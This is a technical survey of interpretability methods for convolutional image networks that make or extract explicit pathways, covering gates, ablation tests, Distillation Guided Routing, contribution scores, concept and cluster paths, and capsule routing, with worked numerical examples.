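# Convolutional networks with explicit pathways: designs, accuracy and validation

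## What a pathway in a convolutional network is

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that classifies images using pattern detectors it learns from labelled examples. Such networks became the standard tool of computer vision in the 2010s, but for most of them nobody can identify the part that produced a particular answer. Some research groups have therefore designed networks in which each image, or each class of images, has a visible route from input to answer. This route, called a pathway, consists of the units in each layer that carry the information behind a prediction or a class.

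The pattern detectors are filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, a filter outputs the weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 turns a row of grey values 0, 0, 9, 9 into 0, 9, 0, where the 9 marks the change from dark to light. The grid of outputs is called the filter's feature map, or channel. A convolutional layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer normally takes all of their maps as input, so later filters can combine edges into ears or wheels. A classifier at the end converts the last maps into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

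Suppose a network has to tell cats from cars, and its last layer has four filters. The classifier averages each map to a single number and adds up those numbers with a different set of weights for each class. A photograph of a cat in a street might give these values:

| Filter | Average of its map | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 1 | 0 |
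| Wheels | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Grey background | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cat score is 6 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 9 and the car score is 0 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, so the answer is "cat". All four filters ran and changed at least one score, and the background filter raised both. A real network repeats this over many layers with hundreds of filters in each, and the filters that contribute to "cat" are not separate from the rest. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call this many-to-many relation between filters and classes filter-class entanglement.

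Entangled filters are still not interchangeable. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports removing one filter from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. So the filters in ordinary networks specialise to some degree, though nothing in the networks' structure shows this.

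### Gates, and how to train them

The elements of a pathway can be filters, but also whole layers, capsules (groups of neurons that output a vector), experts (subnetworks that specialise in some of the inputs), the nodes of a tree or parallel branches. "Unit" covers all of these. Routing is the rule that determines which units receive or pass on information for a given input, and its commonest instrument is the gate, a number that multiplies a unit's output:

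gated map = gate × feature map

Setting the gate on the wheels filter to 0 turns its map into zeros and lowers the car score in the example from 5 to 2. A hard gate is either 0 or 1, while a soft gate can take a value between them or scale the map by any amount. For example, a soft gate of 0.5 would halve the map.

Veit and Belongie (2017), in *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs*, put hard gates on the layers of a residual network, a design that adds each layer's output to its input:

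$$x_l = x_{l-1} + z \cdot F_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad z \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $x_{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$, $F_l$ is the layer's computation and $z$ is the gate. When $z = 0$, the input passes through unchanged and the computer can skip the layer. A soft gate doesn't reduce computation in this way, because the network must compute every layer's output before rescaling it. Hard gates also show exactly which units the network used.

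However, binary gates are harder to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates how the error would change if a weight moved slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a small module might compute a relevance score for the wheels filter and open the gate when the score exceeds 0. If the score for the cat photograph is 0.8, changing it to 0.79 or 0.81 leaves the gate at 1 and the error unchanged, so the slope is zero and the module receives no correction. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) describe the general problem in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. A binary output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradients cannot flow through it.

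The general remedy is to keep the gate at 0 or 1 in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, but treat it as a smooth curve in the backward pass, which computes the corrections. One such curve is the S-shaped sigmoid, whose slope at 0.8 is about 0.21. If opening the wheels gate raises the error at a rate of 0.5, the module now receives a gradient of 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11. Training then lowers the score, and after enough steps the gate closes. The simplest variant, which Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient through the gate unchanged.

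Such a correction is biased because it is calculated for a function that the network did not compute. Veit and Belongie accept this bias. They add random noise to the scores, use a softmax as the smooth substitute, and report that this worked better than training with soft gates and switching to hard ones for testing. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports that such corrections are biased but effective, in a quite different field. The other option is to train without hard gates. Liang and colleagues let their gates take any value from 0 to 1 and add a penalty when the values sum to more than a set limit, which drives many of them towards zero.

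### Built-in and extracted pathways

Designers have made pathways explicit by selecting units for each input, by reserving units for classes, and by splitting the network into parts. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) adds a module to every layer that selects filters for each image. Its training objective rewards selections that carry information about the image, so that different images get different paths. Liang and colleagues instead reserve filters for classes, using a table of gates with one row per class and one column per filter. During part of the training, the last layer's maps are multiplied by the row for the correct class. In networks made of experts, tree nodes or branches, the wiring itself separates the pathways. The choice of design affects what a pathway can explain, because two images of cats may take different paths under per-image selection but share the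 same filters when those are reserved for the class.

All of these are built-in pathways, which the architecture or its training creates. Researchers find extracted pathways by analyzing a network after ordinary training. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) extracted pathways in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* by learning soft gates for a trained network, one image at a time. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) traced how concepts pass from filter to filter across the layers of a convolutional network.

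The border between the two kinds is not sharp. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models, counts a method as built-in if its interpretable parts lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them changes the output directly. By that standard, the class gates of Liang and colleagues are a borderline case, because the network runs without them at test time and only their effect on the trained filters remains. Built-in designs also often need later analysis to establish what their units detect, as *MonoQPM* (2026) notes of interpretable image classifiers.

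A typical paper on pathways claims that the network is as accurate as the standard network it is built on (its backbone), that its units have a meaning people can name, and that its decisions causally depend on the pathway. To test the first claim, the network should be compared with the same backbone after ordinary training on the same data. The claims about meaning and causal role each need separate tests.

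### Measuring what a filter detects

The best-known instrument for meaning comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images, named Broden, with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. Most of the labels mark exact regions of pixels. The method runs every image through the network and finds, for each filter, the threshold that only 0.5% of its outputs exceed. It then enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, marks the region above the threshold, and compares that region with the one labelled for a concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

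$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one region}}$$

If a filter marks 60 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 100 and they share 40, the union is 60 + 100 − 40 = 120 pixels and the intersection over union (IoU) is 40/120 ≈ 0.33. The actual score sums the intersections and the unions over the dataset before dividing. A filter counts as a detector if its best concept scores above 0.04.

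That bar looks very low, but a later study suggests that a filter with a low score can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an "airplane" filter with an IoU of only 0.09, under a slightly different threshold. It still told airplane classes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the 2017 experiments on AlexNet, human judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions that people had written.

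IoU has held up fairly well as a measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics' scores fall when a concept is too narrow or too broad, and IoU was one of five that passed. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, so a metric computed only on those pictures gives "animal" a perfect score. IoU gives "animal" 0.5 and "pet" 1. No metric can make up for a gap in the vocabulary, since a filter for something that Broden does not label will look meaningless.

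*Network Dissection* also contains the clearest evidence that accuracy does not show whether the units of a pathway mean anything. It used a rotation to replace the 256 filter outputs of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of one another. A later step can undo a rotation exactly, so the network loses no ability to classify, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching filter fell by 80%.

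### Sufficiency and necessity

A filter can have a perfectly good name and no influence on the answer. The classifier might give it a weight of zero. To show that a route carries the decision, researchers switch units off. The sufficiency test keeps only the pathway and checks whether the prediction survives. The necessity test removes the pathway and checks whether the prediction fails. For the cat photograph, with ears and fur as the proposed pathway and then with fur alone, the scores are:

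| Filters left on | Cat score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9 | 5 | cat |
| Only ears and fur | 8 | 0 | cat |
| All except ears and fur | 1 | 5 | car |
| Only fur | 2 | 0 | cat |
| All except fur | 7 | 5 | cat |

Ears and fur together pass both tests. Fur alone is sufficient but unnecessary, because the network can still answer "cat" using the ears filter without it. A filter can also be necessary but not sufficient. If the network answered "cat" only when the cat score reached 7, the ears filter would be an example, because the score is only 3 without it and only 6 with it alone.

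Bau and colleagues ran both tests on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training it on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The whole network told ski resorts from everything else with 81.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without those four filters and to 53.5% without the top 20, where chance is 50%. With only the top 20 kept, it was still 77.7%. On average over all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by 3.6%.

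These results are strong for a network that was not designed to have pathways, and any built-in design has to improve on them. However, they cover only one layer, and the ranking already selects filters whose removal does damage. The authors guarded against chance by ranking filters on training images and testing on others. Another safeguard, now used for language models, is to compare the pathway with random sets of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 random sets for each pathway. A weakness of removing filters is that later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

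A visible routing weight cannot replace these tests. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examined a network of the type used for language, with explicit weights for how much each layer draws on earlier ones. It found that the size of a weight diverged sharply from the effect of intervening on that route. The network was not convolutional, but the same mismatch could occur in any design that presents its gates as the explanation.

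### By design or after training

The choice between building pathways in and extracting them later is part of an older dispute about interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that are interpretable by design. She reasons that an explanation produced afterwards cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably interpretable.

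Wang and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that performance and interpretability are inherently in tension. They consider a loss of accuracy undesirable when the consequences are critical. Analyzing a network after training doesn't change its weights, so its accuracy stays the same. Rudin also appeals to high stakes, but fears that an explanation will be misleading.

Both arguments are weaker for image networks than they sound. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and prior offences. For vision, she cites networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes and are "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from. She concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and the Rashomon argument makes it likely that a good one exists but doesn't show how to find it. Her objection to explanations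 applies most directly to a separate model that imitates the first, whereas Wang's gates act on the network's own channels. But these gates can suppress a channel or amplify it up to tenfold, so the pathway they identify is not quite the computation that produced the original answer.

The disagreement persists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) agrees with Rudin, arguing that ordinary training does nothing to tie an explanation's variables to the prediction. *Improving Explanations* (2026) says it is still contentious whether a trade-off with accuracy exists.

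## Pathways extracted from a trained network

Distillation Guided Routing, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known way to extract a pathway from a convolutional network. For each image, it finds a small set of channels that can reproduce the network's output. The name comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, though here the small network is part of the large one. The method became a benchmark for designs with built-in pathways, and *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* compares its own paths with those the method finds.

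### Fitting the gates to an image

Wang and colleagues multiply every channel by a soft gate and choose the gates for an image $x$ by solving

$$\min_{\Lambda}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \lVert \lambda_k \rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original network's list of class probabilities, $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the list with the gates in place, and $\lambda_k$ holds the gates of layer $k$. The first term is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is smallest when the new probabilities $q$ match the original ones $p$. The second term, an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the gates multiplied by $\gamma = 0.05$, so every open gate increases the total. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if the network mistakes a cat for a car, the first term favors gates that reproduce the mistake.

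The four filters of the cat photograph show what this objective rewards. Scores of 9 for "cat" and 5 for "car" correspond to a probability of 98.2% for "cat". Three settings of the gates give these values:

| Gates | Cat score | Car score | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.290 |
| Ears and fur at 1, others at 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
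| Ears at 0.6, others at 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.122 |

The last row is about the best possible. It leaves out both the fur filter, which favoured "cat", and the wheels filter, which favoured "car", and compensates with a lower gate on the ears. The probability of "cat" is still 97.3%. A path found in this way can therefore omit filters that influenced the answer.

The search runs for 30 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, meaning that each step carries over 90% of the previous one. After each step, the procedure clips the gates to between 0 and 10. All gates start at 1, where the gated network and the original agree exactly. The gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore zero at first, and the penalty lowers every gate by 0.005 in the first step. After that, the cross-entropy gradient counteracts the penalty on gates whose channels matter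 to the output, while the other gates keep falling. Under the usual momentum rule, a gate affected only by the penalty reaches zero at step 29, so 30 steps are just enough to close the useless channels.

At the end, it keeps the gates from the step with the lowest total among those where the network's top prediction was unchanged. If no step qualifies, it resets all gates to 1 and counts the whole network as the path.

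### How small the paths are, and what they carry

Most published results use VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Both repeatedly remove the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest weights or outputs, and stop when the network's top prediction changes. Top-5 accuracy in the table counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

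| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Share of channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VGG-16 | 70.79% | 89.99% | 100% |
| Distillation Guided Routing | 70.79% | 88.54% | 13.5% |
| Removal by size of weights | 70.79% | 85.42% | 89.2% |
| Removal by size of outputs | 70.79% | 84.85% | 88.8% |

The top-1 figures are identical because each method accepts only paths that leave the network's first choice unchanged, so they aren't evidence for any of the methods. The top-5 figure is more informative because the methods don't require it to stay the same, and it fell by only 1.45 points. The small share of channels is also a real result, although the two competing methods are weak. They rank channels by size without checking how the channels affect the output, and they can't rescale the remaining channels to compensate for those removed.

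Switching channels off in the original, ungated network is a better test of the paths. VGG-16 has about 4,000 gated channels, and a typical path contains around 540 of them. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of channels in each path with the largest gates, which is about five channels or 0.13% of the total, top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. When they switched off the entire path, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

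This is strong evidence that the largest gates mark channels the network needs for that image. It would be stronger if the experiment had compared this with removing five random channels, or the five most active ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about the rest of the path, because a network that has lost its five most important channels for an image may fail regardless of what the other 535 do.

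### Similar images, similar gates

Wang and colleagues also used an image's gates, a list of about 4,000 numbers, to describe how the network processed it. When they grouped images by the gates of a single layer, the groups matched the true classes more closely in deeper layers. Within a class, the groups followed the layout of the picture. Photographs of the tench, a fish, separated into side views of the fish, anglers squatting with their catch, and a group of awkward cases that included a rotated image.

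To check such groupings, the researchers took 100 random classes and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two ways of dividing each class gave groups of more consistent appearance. Four workers judged each class. They preferred groups based on Wang's gates to groups based on the ordinary outputs of the last pooling layer by 52% to 22%, with 26% seeing no difference. Against groups based on the gates of an earlier design, the Feedback Network, the margin was 38% to 35%, with 27% undecided. That is a difference of 12 votes out of 400, which could easily be chance. Wang's method still has the advantage of using fewer gates, because the Feedback Network has one for every position in every map, about 13 million in all. The workers judged only whether pictures looked alike, so the test doesn't show whether a path explains the network's answer.

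The other application was the detection of adversarial images, which contain faint, calculated changes that make a network misclassify them. When the network misclassified an altered photograph of a tabby cat as a "car wheel", the gates in the early layers stayed close to those for the original photograph, but in the later layers they came to resemble those for real car wheels. When the false answer was "tiger cat", the two sets of gates were hard to tell apart. The method partly explains this pattern, because it requires the gates to reproduce the network's answer, which for the altered photograph is "car wheel".

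The gates still helped detect adversarial images. Wang and colleagues trained standard classifiers to separate real from adversarial images by their gates, using one, five or ten images per class. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random real image above a random adversarial one, was between 0.879 and 0.919, compared with 0.847 reported for an earlier detector. The experiment covered only attacks aimed at a chosen false class. Untargeted attacks mostly end in a class similar to the true one, with nearly the same gates. The attacks were also designed to fool only the image classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to alter the gates too.

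### Paths through units that were off

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection to Distillation Guided Routing in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. The method is a relaxed form of pruning, the search for the smallest part of a network that gives the same response. They argued that this part may include units that were inactive when the full network produced its answer.

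The argument depends on the rectifier (ReLU), the step after each layer that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit computes its first input minus twice its second. With inputs of 3 and 2, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the unit is "dead" for this image. If pruning removes the second input, the result becomes 3, and the unit passes 3 to the next layer. The unit can then help restore the network's original answer, although it contributed nothing to that answer before pruning.

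Khakzar and colleagues also prove that a dead unit has a Shapley value of zero. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output from adding that unit, taken over the possible combinations of the other units in its layer. A dead unit outputs zero, so adding it never changes the network's output, and the average is zero.

One pruning algorithm was deliberately designed to keep dead units, to show how many can end up in an extracted pathway. It repeatedly estimates how much each unit matters and removes the least important one that is not dead. Units are never removed while they are dead, and some become active as others are removed. When the algorithm was run on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units, about 69% of the units in the resulting pathways had been dead in the original network.

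This result applies beyond a single algorithm. A pathway can pass a sufficiency test by reproducing the network's response, even if most of the pathway's units were inactive when the network produced that response.

Distillation Guided Routing itself did much better. With all gates starting at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected units had been dead. Khakzar and colleagues concede that these pathways "still roughly contain the critical neurons", and the pathways overlapped considerably with those from the selection rule they prefer. With gates starting at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways differed much more from the units that were originally active. This is probably because random starting values disrupt the network before the search begins, so the search has to build a working route from whichever gates happen to be open. Wang and colleagues did not discuss their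 choice to start at 1.

The 8% may also overstate the fault in the published method. Khakzar and colleagues define a gate for each neuron, a single position in a feature map, while Wang and colleagues use one gate for a whole channel. A channel is dead only if its map is zero everywhere, which should happen less often than a zero at one position. The objection therefore refutes the claim that reproducing the output is enough to identify the units behind it, but it is only a modest correction to the specific paths from 2018.

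### Selecting units by contribution

The alternative is to rank units by what they contributed in the unaltered network. Khakzar and colleagues propose two scores for a unit with output $a$ and a network response $\Phi$:

$$c_{\text{MCT}} = \left| a\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} \right|, \qquad c_{\text{IntGrad}} = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

The first scoring method multiplies a unit's output by the slope of the response at that point and needs only one run of the network. The second averages the slope as the output rises from zero to its actual value, which took 50 steps in the experiments. Both methods give a dead unit a score of zero. The pathway consists of the highest-scoring units in the whole network.

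For the cat score in the example, both formulas give 6 for ears, 2 for fur, 1 for the grey background and 0 for wheels. A two-filter pathway would therefore contain ears and fur, whereas the distillation objective selected only ears, in weakened form. The result depends on the response being explained. If it were the cat score minus the car score, wheels would contribute −3 and rank above fur in absolute value.

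To see what the pathways encode, the researchers restricted the network to 2% of its units and generated an image that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Pathways from pruning produced something like noise, except for Distillation Guided Routing started at 1. These are single examples, and the quantitative evidence is indirect. The researchers used the pathways to mark important pixels, removed those pixels from the images and retrained the network to measure the loss of accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve means that the pixels mattered more. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the area was 0.574 for the second score and 0.741 for the same calculation applied directly to pixels. It was 0.584 for Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method that involves no pathway. Contribution scores for units thus lead to good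 pixel maps, but the researchers did not compare these with maps from pruned pathways or measure whether a network cut down to the pathway still classifies correctly.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated the contribution of every channel in selected blocks of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they tested the group most correlated with that class by either removing the group's top channels or keeping only those.

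Removing 2% of the channels, selected for the black widow spider, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, destroying recognition required removing fewer channels when they were selected by contribution than when they were selected by activity. This supports ranking units by contribution, although the test compared contribution with activity, not Wang's gates, and examined one block at a time rather than a route through the whole network.

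A list of high-scoring units may not show how they work together. For example, if a filter raises the cat score by 3 through one later channel and lowers it by 3 through another, its total contribution is zero and the list omits it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores complete paths from input to output. A path's score is the product of the slopes of all its connections, averaged as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual image. The scores of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output.

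In a small network without convolutions that reads handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the answer "3". It fed 16,384 onward paths, many of them strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled out. In a small convolutional model of a mouse's retina, with 256 paths between channels, three paths were enough to approximate the pattern of light to which a cell responded at a given moment (a correlation of 0.95). The number of paths grows rapidly with depth, to about 10²⁸ in a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer. Their search finds the strongest paths without listing them all, but they have not applied the method to a large convolutional classifier.

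### Tracing concepts between filters

None of these methods names the units. ConceptFlow, which Mu and colleagues published in September 2025, builds its pathways from named concepts. It replaces a convolutional network's usual classifier with an attention module, which scores how strongly an image shows each concept on a fixed list. It also trains the module together with the network, so it is not purely an analysis of an ordinary network.

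A second tool draws a picture of the pattern each filter has learned. ConceptFlow overlays this picture on the input image, runs the result through the network and records the concept scores. It repeats this for every filter and many images, then compares only each filter's highest-scoring concepts. It connects two filters in neighbouring layers with a conceptual pathway if the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation between the scores for a concept at the first filter and those for another concept at the second is above a threshold.

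The researchers used two small tasks and wrote the concept labels themselves. A three-layer network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even with 99.6% accuracy, using 21 concepts ranging from strokes to whole digits. A five-layer network sorted ten kinds of animal into carnivores and herbivores with 83.9% accuracy, using 49 concepts. A typical pathway for the digit 7 ran from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7". A pathway for seals included "quadrupedal", which the researchers attributed to the animal's four limbs and posture.

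These labels need some caution because a filter's concept scores come from the whole network's response to an altered image, not from the filter's own output. Correlation also has no direction, and a negative correlation counts as a link. In the digit network, the most common pathways ran in both directions, from simple concepts to complex ones and back, which does not fit well with the idea that the network builds digits from strokes.

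Mu and colleagues tested whether the pathways matter by cutting them. They set the weights between filters joined by a pathway to zero, then lowered the correlation threshold to cut more connections. In the digit network, the first cuts did little damage, but by the time they had cut about 30%, accuracy had dropped to around 50%, which is chance. Cutting other connections did much less harm, and accuracy was still about 60% after nearly 95% of them were gone. Accuracy also declined more gradually when the smallest weights were removed first than when the pathways were cut. The correlations therefore pick out connections that the digit network relies on.

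The evidence from the animal task is less convincing. Cutting conceptual pathways did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but accuracy eventually dropped to 40%, while the other two methods levelled off near 60%. The researchers interpret the below-chance result as a sign that they had disrupted essential semantic structure. A simpler explanation is that the damaged network gives the same answer for every image. The two classes make up 60% and 40% of the images, so such a network would score 60% or 40%, depending on which class it predicts.

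### Paths through clusters of activity

A month later, *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) described paths using clusters of activity patterns instead of individual filters. The method runs the training images through a finished network and, at each selected layer, sorts the patterns of activity into a few clusters with k-means, which assigns each pattern to the nearest of a set number of centres. A new image gets the number of its nearest cluster at each selected layer. The path 2→5→1 means cluster 2 in the first selected layer, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last. The network should have processed images with the same path similarly, and a person can look at them side by side.

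To measure how much of the network's decision this short code preserves, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the network's answer from the path alone. The network sorted celebrity portraits into five hair types, including baldness. With five clusters in the final layer, the full path predicted 81% of the answers, compared with 71% for the final layer's cluster alone and 78% for the earlier layers alone. The full path's accuracy rose to 88% with ten clusters in the final layer and levelled off at about 90% with 15. The headline figure of 90% therefore depends heavily on dividing the layer closest to the answer more finely, and the 78% from the earlier layers is better evidence that the path itself carries information.

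Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured path agreement, the share of layers in which an altered image stays in the same cluster as the original. With light random noise (a standard deviation of up to 0.1), it stayed at 97% or more. At 0.25 it was 90%, and above 0.5 it fell below 40% while accuracy was still 73%. Moderate rotation, shifting and resizing had these effects on 1,000 portraits:

| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
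|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Resizing by up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

The paper's text links rotation and resizing to a drop to 78%, but its table shows that shifts have the largest effect. Rotation and resizing together leave agreement at 87.2%. The accuracy column lists 100% for unaltered images, although the network classifies only about 87% of portraits correctly, so the column must either measure agreement with the network's original answers or cover only images it classified correctly.

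The researchers conclude that an image's path through the network is far more sensitive than the network's answer and could serve as an early warning. Part of the difference may come from the clustering, because a tiny change can move an image near the border of one cluster into another, and this counts as a full disagreement in that layer. Each path has four layers, so 80.6% agreement means that fewer than one cluster per image changed on average.

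Unusual paths did help detect images unlike the training data. A variant of the method, which clusters summary statistics of each layer, reached an average AUC of 0.97 for networks trained on portraits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The best competing methods reached 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79. However, the researchers chose the number of clusters using pictures from the same collection as one of the seven test sets of unfamiliar images.

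In their most persuasive experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs a blue one. It scored 96.5% on similar test images and 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned the patches. Two cluster paths revealed this, because the images in each shared a patch colour more consistently than an animal. One contained 4,578 images, of which 4,526 showed dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch. The other contained 4,572 images, of which 4,531 showed cats and 4,567 had a red patch.

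In this test, the correct explanation was known in advance, which is rare in this field. The test examines what the paths reveal about how the network typically behaves, but not whether the clusters cause its outputs. A cluster is a region of a layer's possible activity, so there is no filter or group of filters that could be switched off to test its effect. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlation rather than causal proof.

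## Capsule networks and the Dynamic-K layer

Capsule networks compute the pathway as part of the prediction. For each image, they calculate how much each unit passes on to each unit in the next layer, and these amounts should show which parts belong to which object. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced the best-known version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*.

A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector that describes one entity, such as the loop of a handwritten 9. An ordinary filter outputs only one number at each position. The length of the capsule's vector represents the probability that the entity is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant. If the loop tilts a little, the vector should turn but keep its length.

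The original network has three layers. A convolutional layer with 256 filters feeds 1,152 "primary" capsules of eight numbers each, and these feed ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each. The network predicts the digit whose capsule has the longest vector. Routing happens only between the primary capsules and the digit capsules.

### Routing by agreement

Each lower capsule $i$ starts by predicting the output of each higher capsule $j$. It does so by multiplying its own output $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$, which can encode how a part relates to a whole, for example where a 9 must be if its loop is here:

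$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

The network then repeats four calculations, usually three times:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

The coupling coefficients $c_{ij}$ of a lower capsule add up to 1, so they divide its output among the higher capsules. The weighted sum $s_j$ combines the predictions for one higher capsule. "Squashing" then shortens this sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction, which gives the capsule's output $v_j$. The last step measures how well each prediction agrees with that output and adds the result to the routing score $b_{ij}$. All scores start at zero, so the first split is equal. The network learns the matrices by gradient descent but recalculates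 the coefficients for every image. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes that this recalculation happens in testing as well as in training.

The digits 6 and 9 make a good example, because both consist of a loop and a stroke and differ only in how these are arranged. Suppose that the loop capsule's output is (0.8, 0.4) and its matrix for "9" has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Its prediction is then (1.6 + 0.4, −0.8 + 0.8) = (2, 0). With made-up values for the other three predictions, one routing step looks like this:

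| | "9" capsule | "6" capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the loop | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Prediction from the stroke | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Sum with all coefficients at 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Output after squashing | (0.79, 0.20) | (0.20, 0) |
| Length of the output | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Agreement with the loop's prediction | 1.57 | 0 |
| Agreement with the stroke's prediction | 1.77 | 0.20 |
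| New coefficient for the loop | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| New coefficient for the stroke | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The two predictions for "9" nearly match, while those for "6" largely cancel. The loop's new coefficient for "9" is $e^{1.57}/(e^{1.57}+e^{0})$, or about 0.83. The new coefficients raise the length of the "9" vector to 0.92 and lower that of the "6" vector to 0.03.

### The tree of parts and wholes

Sabour and colleagues describe the outcome as a parse tree in which each active capsule is a node and routing connects it to a parent in the layer above, attaching parts to their wholes. The network's wiring is fixed, but each image should produce its own tree. *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks* (2018) calls a group of capsules that agree on a parent a "relevance path". The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) lists interpretability among the goals of the approach. A study of medical images,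 *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025), still describes these networks as "considered inherently interpretable".

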